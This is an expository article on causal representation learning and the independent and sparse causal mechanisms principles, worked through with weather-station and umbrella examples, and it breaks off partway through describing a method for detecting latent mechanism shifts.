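# Causal representation learning and independent mechanisms as foundations for invariance

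## What are causal mechanisms, environments and representations?

Causal representation learning is a field of machine learning that looks for causes and effects in raw data such as images or text. It combines two older subjects, causal inference and representation learning. Causal inference is the study of what would happen if somebody changed something, rather than of which things usually occur together. Representation learning is the study of how a program can turn raw measurements into a shorter description that is useful for many tasks.

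*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out much of the field's programme. It starts from the problem that ordinary statistical prediction is reliable only while conditions stay the same. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, but releasing storks would not raise the birth rate.

Some relations carry over from one setting to another. A relation is invariant across a stated set of settings if it is the same in all of them. The set has to be stated because a relation can be the same in ten hospitals and different in an eleventh. One explanation for why some relations carry over is that the world is built from separate causal mechanisms, so a relation that expresses one mechanism stays the same when the others change. Judging this explanation requires a fairly exact idea of what a mechanism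 is.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for producing each of them. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the rule for variable number i as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, which are its direct causes among the variables in the model. Uᵢ is a noise term for everything else that affects Xᵢ, and fᵢ is a fixed function. The formula uses := instead of an equals sign because the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and rearranging the formula does not turn an effect into a cause. The graph of the model has a node for each variable and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. Most work assumes that the arrows never form a loop, so one can compute the variables in order, starting with those that have no parents.

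Suppose that the weather stations of some country stand either high or low, and that each is either cold or warm on average over the year. Altitude affects temperature and temperature does not affect altitude, so the graph is a single arrow. Let U₁ and U₂ be two random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The model then has two rules:

- Altitude := high if U₁ is below 0.2, and low otherwise.
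- Temperature := cold if U₂ is below a threshold, and warm otherwise. The threshold is 0.9 for a high station and 0.2 for a low one.

U₂ stands for lakes, slopes, winds and whatever else makes one station colder than another at the same height. The model requires the two noise terms to be independent. If the surveyors had preferred high ground in the north of the country, where it is colder anyway, latitude would affect both altitude and temperature, and the noise terms would be dependent. Latitude would then need to be a separate variable in the model.

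A variable's causal mechanism is the rule that produces it from its parents. One can write it as a function with noise, as above, or average over the noise and write it as a conditional distribution. The mechanism for temperature is then two probabilities, P(cold given high) = 0.9 and P(cold given low) = 0.2. Altitude has no parents in this model, so its mechanism is the single probability P(high) = 0.2.

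The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) states explicitly that what counts as a direct cause depends on which variables are in the model. If we add air pressure to the weather model, some of altitude's effect on temperature runs through pressure. If we add enough such intermediate variables, the direct arrow from altitude to temperature disappears, even though nothing in the world has changed. This seems like a technicality as long as everybody agrees on which variables to include.

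Instead of structural models, statisticians often use potential outcomes, the results a person would have with and without a treatment. But *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares the main frameworks for causation, notes that structural models centre on the invariance of mechanisms under intervention, which is the property at issue here.

### Interventions and environments

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others in place. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value. For example, warming every station with heaters replaces the temperature rule with "Temperature := warm" and removes the arrow from altitude to temperature. A soft intervention changes how a variable is determined without fixing its value. A warmer climate might lower the threshold for high stations from 0.9 to 0.7, but altitude would still affect temperature.

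An intervention replaces a mechanism, so merely selecting the cases in which a variable happens to have some value does not count as one. This difference mattered in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where a system learned from images which parts of a simulated domino scene affect which others. Extra records from interventions let the system recover the true causal graph, but the same number of extra records from passive observation left six connections whose direction it could not determine.

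An environment is a setting that supplies its own data distribution, such as a country, a laboratory or a period of time. Environments differ because some mechanisms differ, so one can think of a change of environment as an intervention, even if nobody made it on purpose. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, are mainly interested in the case where the analyst knows that the data come from several settings but does not know what changed between them. The environment need not be random. In *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021), it is a label that the experimenter chooses, and there is no probability distribution over environments. Without such a distribution, the environments already seen are not a random sample of those to come, so the usual statistical reasons for generalising from a sample do not apply.

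### One example, factored two ways

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate mechanisms with the altitude and temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. In a version with invented numbers, P(high) is 0.2 in the first country, as above, and 0.6 in the second. The second country may be more mountainous, or more of its stations may have been placed at high altitude. The physics relating altitude to temperature is the same in both, so P(cold given high) is 0.9 and P(cold given low) is 0.2 in each.

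If each country has 1,000 stations, the first has 200 high stations, 180 of them cold, and 800 low ones, 160 of them cold. So 180 of its 340 cold stations, or 53 per cent, are high. The second country has 600 high stations, 540 of them cold, and 400 low ones, 80 of them cold. So 540 of its 620 cold stations, or 87 per cent, are high.

Anyone who wants to describe the joint distribution of altitude and temperature can split it into factors in two ways:

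P(altitude, temperature) = P(altitude) × P(temperature given altitude)

P(altitude, temperature) = P(temperature) × P(altitude given temperature)

Both factorisations are arithmetically correct. The top line is the causal factorisation, because each factor is the mechanism of one variable. The bottom line is the reverse factorisation, and its factors don't correspond to any real process, since a station's temperature does not produce its altitude.

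| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal factorisation** | | |
| P(high) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| P(cold given high) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(cold given low) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Reverse factorisation** | | |
| P(cold) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| P(high given cold) | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| P(high given warm) | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Only one mechanism differs between the countries, so one factor and one of the three numbers change in the causal factorisation, while both factors and all three numbers change in the reverse factorisation. A forecaster who learned to guess temperature from altitude in the first country can use the same rule in the second, but one who learned to guess altitude from temperature will put the chance that a cold station is high at 53 per cent when it is 87 per cent. The forecaster could not have foreseen this error from the first country's data.

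The same example shows the difference between observing and intervening. Among the cold stations in the first country, 53 per cent are high. If every station in that country were cooled until it was cold, 20 per cent of them would be high, as before, because cooling a station does not change its altitude.

For any number of variables the causal factorisation has the same form, with one mechanism for each variable given its parents:

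P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ given PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ given PAₙ)

The weather example was set up so that altitude could change while the temperature mechanism stayed the same. The independent causal mechanisms principle is that real mechanisms also behave this way, neither influencing nor carrying information about one another. This is a substantive claim about the world that the factorisation does not imply.

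### From named variables to raw data

The discussion so far, like most causal methods, assumes that someone has already chosen the variables, such as altitude and temperature. Causal discovery tries to find the arrows between named columns in a table, and causal reasoning uses those arrows to work out the effects of interventions. A photograph has pixels instead of named columns, and no useful causal model has an arrow from one pixel to its neighbour.

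*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) contains a small example of the gap between causal variables and the data they generate. Its images show a few balls, some on a tray, one on a seesaw, and one that may be hidden from view. Four yes-or-no variables generate each image. Two of them affect a third, and the third affects the fourth. One of 16 combinations of these variables is enough to describe the state of a scene, but the data consist only of 256 pixel values for each of 10,000 images, and no single pixel value represents a ball.

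Variables like these four, which help to generate the data but which nobody measures directly, are latent variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write the step from latent variables to data as

X = g(S)

where S is the short list of latent variables, X is the long list of pixels, and g is the mixing function. For a photograph, g covers everything that happens between the objects and the image file, including light, lens and sensor. The learner does not know g. The usual simplifying assumption is that two different states of the scene never give the same image, so that in principle one could work backwards. (The ball images are a little messier, since there the latent variables fix only the probability of each pixel's value.)

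An encoder is a learned function meant to invert g. It takes in the pixels and outputs a few numbers, which are the representation. A perfect encoder would recover S exactly. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats a representation as a set of measurements of the latent variables. This view is useful because we can then ask, as we would of any instrument, whether each number responds to one latent variable or several, and whether it is good enough to stand in for the real variable in a given causal calculation.

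Causal analysis is hard to do directly on pixels because a small change in the causal variables can alter much of an image. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with a finger that supports a small object. When the finger moves, the object falls. Only one position changed and another followed from it, but a large part of the image is different. If someone moves the camera or dims the light, every pixel may change although the finger and the object have stayed where they were. The pattern in the weather table, where one changed mechanism meant one changed factor, is therefore not visible in the pixels, even if it holds for the objects.

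Schölkopf and colleagues define the aim of causal representation learning as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. Fully achieving this means learning the latent variables, the graph that connects them and the mechanisms along its arrows, all from X. They concede that this may often be unrealistic, and would accept variables that support the causal statements a particular task needs. For example, a robot that picks things up needs to separate an object from its position and lighting, but it probably doesn't need to represent the grain of the table.

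*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) traces parts of this programme to two older methods: factor analysis, which psychologists used to infer hidden traits from test scores, and independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources. The causal version drops the requirement that the hidden variables be independent of one another. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, forks and knives tend to appear together in photographs, but a good representation should still treat them as two things because a person can pick up one without the other.

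Researchers often make the task easier by supplying part of the answer. The domino system of Ding and colleagues learned from images labeled with the numerical value of every variable, so it had to find the arrows but not the variables. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that without such labels, researchers must first establish which latent variables can be distinguished at all using the observations.

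### Identifiability

That earlier question is about identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the assumptions, would determine it up to a stated set of harmless ambiguities. Ten thousand images may be too few to estimate a quantity that a billion would determine, but this is a problem of sample size. Collecting more images of the same kind does not make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable.

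This kind of failure already occurs with the first country's weather table. A model with an arrow from altitude to temperature reproduces the table exactly, and so does a model with an arrow from temperature to altitude and the reverse factors as its supposed mechanisms. More stations from the same country would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't favour either model. The two models belong to one equivalence class, the set of solutions that the data and assumptions cannot distinguish. Data from the second country may distinguish them, but only if we assume something about how mechanisms change.

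With latent variables, the equivalence class can be much larger. Suppose an encoder takes photographs of weather stations and outputs two numbers. If these are temperature and altitude in feet, where the scientist expected altitude in metres and then temperature, the difference does not matter, because order and units are conventions. But suppose the numbers are altitude plus temperature and altitude minus temperature. A program could redraw the photograph from them equally well, because they contain the same information. They are useless as causal variables, however, because the heaters would change both numbers at once and neither number has its own mechanism. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen stress that images from a single unchanging source do not, in general, rule out scrambled solutions like this.

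### When past invariance is evidence

P(cold given high) was 0.9 in both countries, but this is weak evidence that it will be 0.9 in a third country if the first two hardly differ. Peters and colleagues point out that when all environments are identical, every relation in the data is invariant, including the useless ones. The two countries did differ in altitude, and the temperature relation stayed the same, but it has not yet been tested against any other change.

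A causal relation can also change. Peters and colleagues can guarantee that a variable keeps the same relation to its full set of direct causes only as long as nothing intervenes on that variable itself. If the third country is warmed by an ocean current, its high stations may be cold only half the time, so the 0.9 no longer holds even though altitude still causes temperature. Past invariance justifies expecting 0.9 again only if there is some reason to think that whatever sets the next country apart will leave this mechanism unchanged. If the data are photographs, one also needs a reason to think that the encoder has found altitude and temperature.

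## What does it mean for causal mechanisms to be independent?

Schölkopf and colleagues divide the independent causal mechanisms principle into two claims. The influence claim is that changing one mechanism does not change the others. The information claim is that knowing some mechanisms gives no information about the rest.

For the weather stations, the influence claim means that building more stations on mountains does not change how altitude affects temperature. How many mechanisms differ between two real countries is a separate question, which the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis addresses. The information claim means that learning that 20 per cent of a country's stations are high gives no information about how often a high station is cold.

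The factors of the reverse factorisation do carry information about each other. Suppose an analyst has seen the first two countries, expects the same temperature rule in a third, and learns that 48 per cent of the third country's stations are cold. If p is the share of high stations, the share of cold ones is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), so p must be 0.4. The analyst can then use P(cold) and the temperature rule to work out P(high given cold), the share of cold stations that are high, which is 0.36/0.48, or 75 per cent.

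Both claims are about the mechanisms, which can be independent even when the variables are strongly statistically dependent. Altitude and temperature, for example, are strongly dependent in both countries because the temperature mechanism links them.

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate independence with an example from vision. We normally assume that an object's shape is independent of where we are standing, and this lets us infer the shape from what we see. From a few special viewpoints, the edges of separate objects line up and we see something that isn't there, but the assumption is useful because such coincidences are rare.

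### From autonomy to modularity

The influence claim comes from economics. In the 1930s the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch asked which relations found in economic data would still hold if some part of the economy changed, and called a relation autonomous to the extent that it would. Trygve Haavelmo, who had worked under Frisch, illustrated this in 1944 with a car. On a flat, dry road, one can accurately measure how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. This relation is good enough for driving, but it may fail if any part of the engine changes. The physical laws that govern the separate parts would still hold, so they are more autonomous. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Haavelmo with the assumption that changing one structural equation leaves the others unchanged.

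Herbert Simon used invariance to define causal order. As the economist Kevin Hoover describes it, the true order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. If we move weather stations uphill, the share of high stations that are cold stays at 90 per cent while the share of cold stations that are high goes up, so altitude comes before temperature in the causal order. John Aldrich, who wrote a history of these ideas in economics, held that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is.

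The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the idea part of the definition of a causal model. In Pearl's framework, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged, a property usually called modularity. In a passage that Schölkopf and colleagues quote, Pearl also suggested that causal discovery may work best in long-running studies whose conditions vary slightly, because the variation destroys accidental independences and preserves structural ones. Frisch and Haavelmo had treated autonomy as a matter of degree, to be judged case by case. Pearl's definition is tidier, but it cannot guarantee that a real engine or economy has parts that can be replaced one at a time.

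### Measuring shared information

The information claim needs a different kind of measure. Statistics measures information between quantities that vary, whereas a mechanism may be a fixed rule, with nothing to correlate. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, therefore use the length of descriptions. Suppose we write a mechanism down as a string of zeros and ones. The string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The information that two strings x and y share is

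I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. (This and the later equations in K hold up to a constant that does not depend on the strings.) If a joint description saves no length over two separate ones, the strings are algorithmically independent.

Two strings can be identical and still share little information in this sense. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same thousand binary digits. We would suspect that they had conferred until we noticed that the digits were those of π. A short program can print these digits, so each string contains little information that the two could share.

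Applied to a causal model, the principle becomes

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ given PA₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ given PAₙ))

In words, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another. Janzing and Schölkopf reject any causal graph whose factors violate this equation.

We can restate one of their examples using weather stations. Let x be +1 for a high station and −1 for a low one, with equal numbers of each, and let y be the temperature in degrees. In each group, y follows a bell curve with mean μ + λx and standard deviation σ. If μ = 5, λ = −3 and σ = 2, high stations average 2 degrees and low ones 8. The altitude mechanism is a coin toss, which takes almost no information to describe. Describing the temperature mechanism takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ, none of which appear in the description of the altitude mechanism.

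In the reverse factorisation, the distribution of temperature has two humps, and describing it already takes all three numbers. The other factor is

P(high given y) = ½ (1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²))

which is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at exactly 5 degrees. It depends on μ and λ/σ², and both follow from the numbers already used for the humps. So the reverse factors share information. If temperature really produced altitude, it would be a strange coincidence that the curve crosses one half precisely midway between the humps. If we shifted the curve by a degree and left the humps in place, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves.

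Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the total description length of the factors in the wrong direction is at most twice that of the factors in the right direction. The comparison depends on describing the factors separately. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that describing x and then y given x takes the same length as describing y and then x given y, so compressing the data as a whole does not favour either direction.

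No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on a string's complexity, but there may always be a shorter program that prints the same string.

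The algorithmic version makes the information claim precise, but it is hard to apply. Janzing and Schölkopf set no general threshold for how much shared information between two particular strings is too much, because it depends on the context. In the yes-or-no version of the weather example, rounded probabilities like 0.2 and 0.9 are so short that there is almost nothing to compare. Applying the algorithmic version also requires a substitute for K.

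### Independence across environments

With data from many environments, the information claim can instead take a statistical form, based on exchangeability. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) illustrates this with two urns that hold different proportions of black balls. A coin toss selects one urn, and someone draws balls from it with replacement. The order of the draws does not matter, but the draws are not independent, because each black ball makes it more likely that the coin selected the urn with more black balls. De Finetti's theorem says that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this form, with a hidden parameter drawn once and observations that are independent given that parameter.

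Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, prove a version for pairs of yes-or-no variables (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on. It assumes that the sequence of pairs is exchangeable and that, for every n,

Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁, given X₁, …, Xₙ.

There are then two hidden parameters, θ and ψ, such that θ governs how each X arises and ψ governs how each Y arises from its X:

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ given xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ given θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

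Because μ and ν are separate measures, θ and ψ are statistically independent. We can treat each country as one draw of both parameters, where θ sets the share of high stations and ψ sets the temperature rule. Knowing a country's share of high stations then does not help to predict its temperature rule, as the information claim requires. The theorem shows what the principle means for data that one could collect. It does not show that real mechanisms are independent, because its condition on the Y's already expresses the principle.

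We can also use the condition to find which variable is the cause. Suppose we see two stations from the same country, which is equally likely to be the first or the second. A high station is cold with probability 0.9 whatever the altitude of the other station. But a cold station is high with probability 0.79 if the other station is cold and 0.70 if it is warm, because a second cold station makes it more likely that we are in the country with more high stations. The independence therefore holds only in the direction from altitude to temperature.

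Only θ varies in this example. Guo and colleagues' identification result needs both parameters to vary, but Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* that variation in either is enough, provided there are no accidental independences. If neither varies, every country has the same distribution and the two directions are indistinguishable again. Reizinger and colleagues also add layers for hidden sources and raw observations, and show that several methods for recovering latent variables rely on the same kind of variation.

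Differences among environments make it harder to apply a result from one place in another, but Guo and colleagues note that this method uses those differences to reveal the causal structure. It needs many environments to do so. In simulations with two samples from each environment, they tried up to 4,000 environments for a single pair of variables, 10,000 for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. Even the smallest of these figures is far larger than the number of countries in the world. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the environments are independent random draws, which is hard to defend when the data come from whichever hospitals or countries happened to supply them.

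### Telling cause from effect

If all the data come from one environment, researchers can instead restrict what a mechanism may look like. An additive noise model assumes

Y := f(X) + E

where the noise E is independent of X. The cause moves the effect up or down but does not change the scatter around it.

Suppose f(X) is X². For any given X, Y scatters around X² in the same way. But when Y is near 4, X is near either 2 or −2, and when Y is near 0, X is near 0. No function of Y plus independent noise could produce this pattern, so an additive noise model fits in only one direction. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, review proofs that this is normally the case. The best-known exception is Y = αX + E, where X and E are Gaussian with variances σ_X² and σ_E². A linear model from Y to X, with slope ασ_X²/(α²σ_X² + σ_E²), then fits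 equally well.

Other exceptions require a special match between the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect. Mooij and colleagues consider such a match unlikely, a judgment that relies on the independence of mechanisms. They describe the resulting rule, that the direction with an additive noise model is probably the causal one, as an empirical assumption.

To apply the rule, one fits a curve that predicts Y from X and measures how strongly the errors depend on X. One then repeats this with X and Y swapped and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence. Mooij and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a version of this procedure finds the correct causal direction with enough data if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction.

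Mooij and colleagues also collected 100 pairs of real variables, such as altitude and temperature at weather stations, from 37 datasets in fields including meteorology, medicine and economics. They used background knowledge to justify the true causal direction of each pair, and tested methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables were single numbers. Pairs from the same dataset shared one unit of weight, because four measurements of the same shellfish, for example, are not four independent tests. The original additive noise method got 63 ± 10 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They had compared 37 methods, and estimated that an accuracy of 65 per cent would be statistically significant only with about 120 units of weight, whereas the benchmark had 37.

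The collection has since grown to 108 pairs, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) still calls it the only real-world benchmark for this problem. Accuracy has improved moderately:

- *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tested two versions of an additive noise method on 98 pairs. One got 66.3 per cent right and the other 54.1 per cent.
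- *FoundCause* (2026) presents a network trained in advance to infer causal graphs from new datasets. It got 78 of 102 pairs right, or 76.5 per cent. With weighting this falls to 68.4 per cent, slightly below the 69.8 per cent of SLOPPY, a method designed for pairs.
- Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, reran several methods without tuning and forced them to answer every pair. SLOPE, which compares the description lengths of regression models, scored 77.2 per cent with weighting. Its published figure of 82.4 per cent appears to leave out the pairs on which it abstained.

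These results are better than guessing, but they support the information claim only if the methods succeed by detecting independent mechanisms, and they may succeed for other reasons. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* notes that the causes in the benchmark are discrete more often than the effects, so a method could do well by noticing which variable takes fewer values. Mooij and colleagues found that comparing each variable's standard deviation with its range was quite informative about direction. They could not fully explain why some methods beat chance.

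Stienstra checked this directly for a new method, which sorts each variable by the other and runs an ordinary file compressor on the results. The method scored 74.7 per cent on the real pairs. On noise-free reversible relations, where in theory neither direction should stand out, it scored 27.6 per cent instead of the expected 50 or so, because rounding the data interacted with the shape of the curves. A method can therefore score in the seventies while partly measuring something other than causal asymmetry.

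### Can mechanisms always change separately?

The benchmark does not test the influence claim, which philosophers have disputed under the name of modularity. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in 1999 as part of what it means for equations to describe causes. Nancy Cartwright replied in 2002 that many causal systems are not modular. In one of her examples, several causal relations govern the flow of fuel and air through a car's carburettor, and the strength of each depends on the shape of the same chamber. A mechanic who reshapes the chamber to change one relation changes the others too. She concludes that the relations are causal even though nobody can alter them one at a time, and that whether a system is modular depends on how it is built.

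Hausman and Woodward answer that an intervention need only be possible in principle, so what a mechanic can do with a real carburettor does not settle the question. They say that if two relations could not change separately even in principle, their equations do not describe two distinct mechanisms.

A modeller can often follow this advice by adding the chamber's shape to the model as a variable. Each flow then depends on the shape as well as on the other flows, and reshaping the chamber becomes an intervention on one variable. This seems a reasonable repair, but it turns modularity partly into a rule about what to count as a mechanism, and an engineer cannot use that rule to predict whether the current equations will still hold after the next change. Cartwright's objection therefore still matters for prediction, even if Hausman and Woodward are right about the meaning of causation.

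A related difficulty comes from physics. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) notes that physical interactions involve mutual influence, which makes it hard to explain how one-way causal arrows arise.

### Systems whose parts fit each other

The information claim can fail even when the influence claim holds. Suppose a ski company places the weather stations and builds high ones only in countries where high ground is reliably cold. We could then infer a good deal about the temperature rule from the share of high stations, even though moving a station would not change the rule.

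Janzing and Schölkopf describe the general case by comparing the distribution of the cause to a source that emits values, and the mechanism to a machine that processes them. If we know that the source feeds the machine but the two still share information, they conclude that the designs of the two must also be causally linked, perhaps because the same engineer built both. On this view, shared information means that the model has left something out, such as the ski company's siting policy.

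Evolution, design and training all create links of this kind. A fish's enzymes tend to work best near the temperature of the water it lives in, so the enzymes carry information about the habitat. An engineer chooses an amplifier to suit a particular microphone. Training adjusts all the layers of a neural network together, so each layer suits the output of the one before. In such systems, the parts may share information in the true causal direction as well as the reverse, so inferring direction from the absence of shared information is no longer justified.

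Taking the background into account can remove some of the shared information. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two unrelated people, whose genomes share much because both are human. A description of what is typical of human genomes accounts for most of the similarity, and whatever remains may point to a closer family connection. Similarly, an analyst who knows what the ski company was looking for can allow for it. This is harder when the tuning came from millions of years of selection or a long training run, because nobody has a short description of everything the parts were tuned to.

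The influence claim may also fail, depending on whether the tuning is still going on. Warming the water for an afternoon does not change which enzymes a fish's genes encode, but keeping it warm for a thousand generations may. Overwriting one layer of a trained network does not change the next layer's weights, although that layer may no longer compute anything useful. If training then resumes, the next layer adapts, so a change in one mechanism has changed another.

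## Do real changes alter only a few mechanisms at a time?

The independent causal mechanisms principle allows one mechanism to change while the others stay the same, but it leaves open how many will change between one hospital or country and the next. In the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, Schölkopf and colleagues propose that small changes in a distribution tend to be local in the causal factorisation, so they "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

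The claim that only a few mechanisms change at a time is a further claim about the world, although Schölkopf and colleagues present it as a consequence of independence. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms, and whether each one changes in a new environment depends on the toss of its own weighted coin. The changes are independent however we weight the coins. If each coin gives "change" one time in ten, an average of one mechanism changes, but at nine times in ten the average is nine, and all ten change in 35 per cent of environments. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) points out that in the extreme case, where every mechanism differs in every environment, the independence principle holds trivially but comparing environments reveals nothing about the mechanisms.

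Researchers also disagree about what counts as sparse. Reizinger and colleagues require only that some mechanisms stay the same, so nine out of ten could change. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) requires the probability that any given mechanism differs between two environments to be below one half.

### Speed of adaptation

If few mechanisms change, a model with the right causal structure should need little relearning. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to tell cause from effect. In one of its examples, rain causes people to open umbrellas. A change of climate alters how often it rains, but not what people do when it rains.

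Suppose the cause A and the effect B can each take N values. A table for P(A) has N − 1 free numbers, and a table for P(B given A) has N(N − 1). If only P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 numbers (9 when N = 10), while a model with the arrow reversed has to relearn all N² − 1 (99 when N = 10).

Bengio and colleagues trained both models until they fitted the original data equally well, changed P(A), and then fed them examples from the new distribution one at a time. Over 10,000 runs with ten values, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, because either model can fit the new distribution given enough data. Many short episodes are therefore more informative than one long one. To learn the direction automatically, they minimised

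R = −log[q L(A→B) + (1 − q) L(B→A)]

where q is the current probability that A causes B, and each L is the likelihood that a model accumulated while adapting. Minimising R raises q whenever the model with A as the cause adapted better.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found a gap in the argument. Mathematical guarantees for this kind of training usually depend mainly on the distance between the old and new parameters, not on how many parameters have to change. Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the intervention is on the cause, the squared distance is at least N times larger for the reversed model than for the causal model. But when the intervention is on the effect and cuts its link to the cause, the reversed model can start closer to its target than the causal model does.

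In their simulations with 20 values, which generated distributions the same way Bengio and colleagues did, the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of the two kinds of intervention, because its lead after interventions on the cause was larger than the reversed model's lead after interventions on the effect. With a second way of generating distributions, which removed a statistical asymmetry between cause and effect, the causal model had a slight lead after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after interventions on the effect.

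Only one mechanism changed in each of these simulations, so a model with the wrong causal direction can adapt faster even when the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is true. The speed advantage of causal models also seems modest in larger models. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models.

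### Counting the changes

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) compares candidate causal graphs by counting mechanism changes. Each graph factorises the joint distribution into its own set of conditional distributions. A graph's mechanism shift score is the number of these conditionals that differ between two environments, summed over all pairs of environments. The method prefers the graph with the lowest score.

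In an invented example with three cities, it rains more often in the second city than in the first. The third has as much rain as the first but more wind, so fewer people open an umbrella when it rains.

| | First city | Second city | Third city |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain causes umbrellas** | | | |
| P(rain) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P(umbrella given rain) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| P(umbrella given dry) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
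| **Umbrellas cause rain** | | | |
| P(umbrella) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| P(rain given umbrella) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| P(rain given no umbrella) | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With rain as the cause, one conditional differs between the first and second cities, one between the first and third, and two between the second and third, so the score is 4. With umbrellas as the cause, both conditionals differ in every pair, and the score is 6. If we checked only whether each conditional is constant across all three cities, the graphs would tie, because neither has a constant conditional. We have to compare the cities in pairs to make use of the fact that most pairs differ in only one mechanism.

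Perry and colleagues prove that the true graph never scores higher than a rival. If a variable's mechanism changes, its conditional distribution also changes in every other graph, whichever variables that graph treats as its parents. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations. Such a cancellation would occur if people in the third city also opened umbrellas on 15 per cent of dry days, perhaps against the sun. P(umbrella) would then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24, the same as in the first city. Only one conditional would differ between these two cities in either graph, so comparing them would no longer count in favour of the true direction.

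The true graph wins outright if there are enough environments and every mechanism sometimes changes and sometimes stays the same. Suppose each mechanism differs between two environments with the same probability ρ. Perry and colleagues' upper bound on the probability of failure is then

M × (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2)

for an even number n of environments, where M is the number of graphs in the equivalence class. With two variables, M is 2. Getting the bound below 5 per cent takes 26 environments if ρ is 0.5, and 80 if ρ is either 0.1 or 0.9. (These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer environments may be enough in practice.) So the method benefits from a mixture of changed and unchanged mechanisms, and very rare changes slow it down as much as very common ones.

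Simulations by Perry and colleagues supported this. They generated random graphs with six variables and first supplied the method with the true list of which conditionals differed. As they added environments, the method recovered the whole graph, while a standard method that pooled all the data recovered only the equivalence class. In further simulations with three environments of 500 samples each, the results depended on the statistical test used to detect a changed conditional. A flexible test did best, and one that assumes linear relations did noticeably worse.

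Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. A single graph had the lowest score, and most of its arrows matched the network that biologists had proposed. The mismatches occurred where the literature is ambiguous or suggests feedback loops. However, the method started from the equivalence class of the proposed network, so it only had to find the directions of some arrows. Laboratory treatments are also usually meant to act on particular molecules, so any sparsity in the changes may reflect how scientists design experiments more than how environments differ in general.

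The method's other assumptions are strong. All environments must share one graph without loops, the analyst must know which data came from which environment, and any hidden common cause must be constant within each environment. Perry and colleagues say that sparsity is necessary but hard to verify, and they call it a hypothesis.

### Finding shifts among latent variables

The score requires measured variables. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) looks for changes among latent variables without first recovering those variables or their graph. It assumes that the latent variables Z affect one another linearly and that the data are X = GZ, where the unknown matrix G is the same in every environment.

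Their method has three steps:

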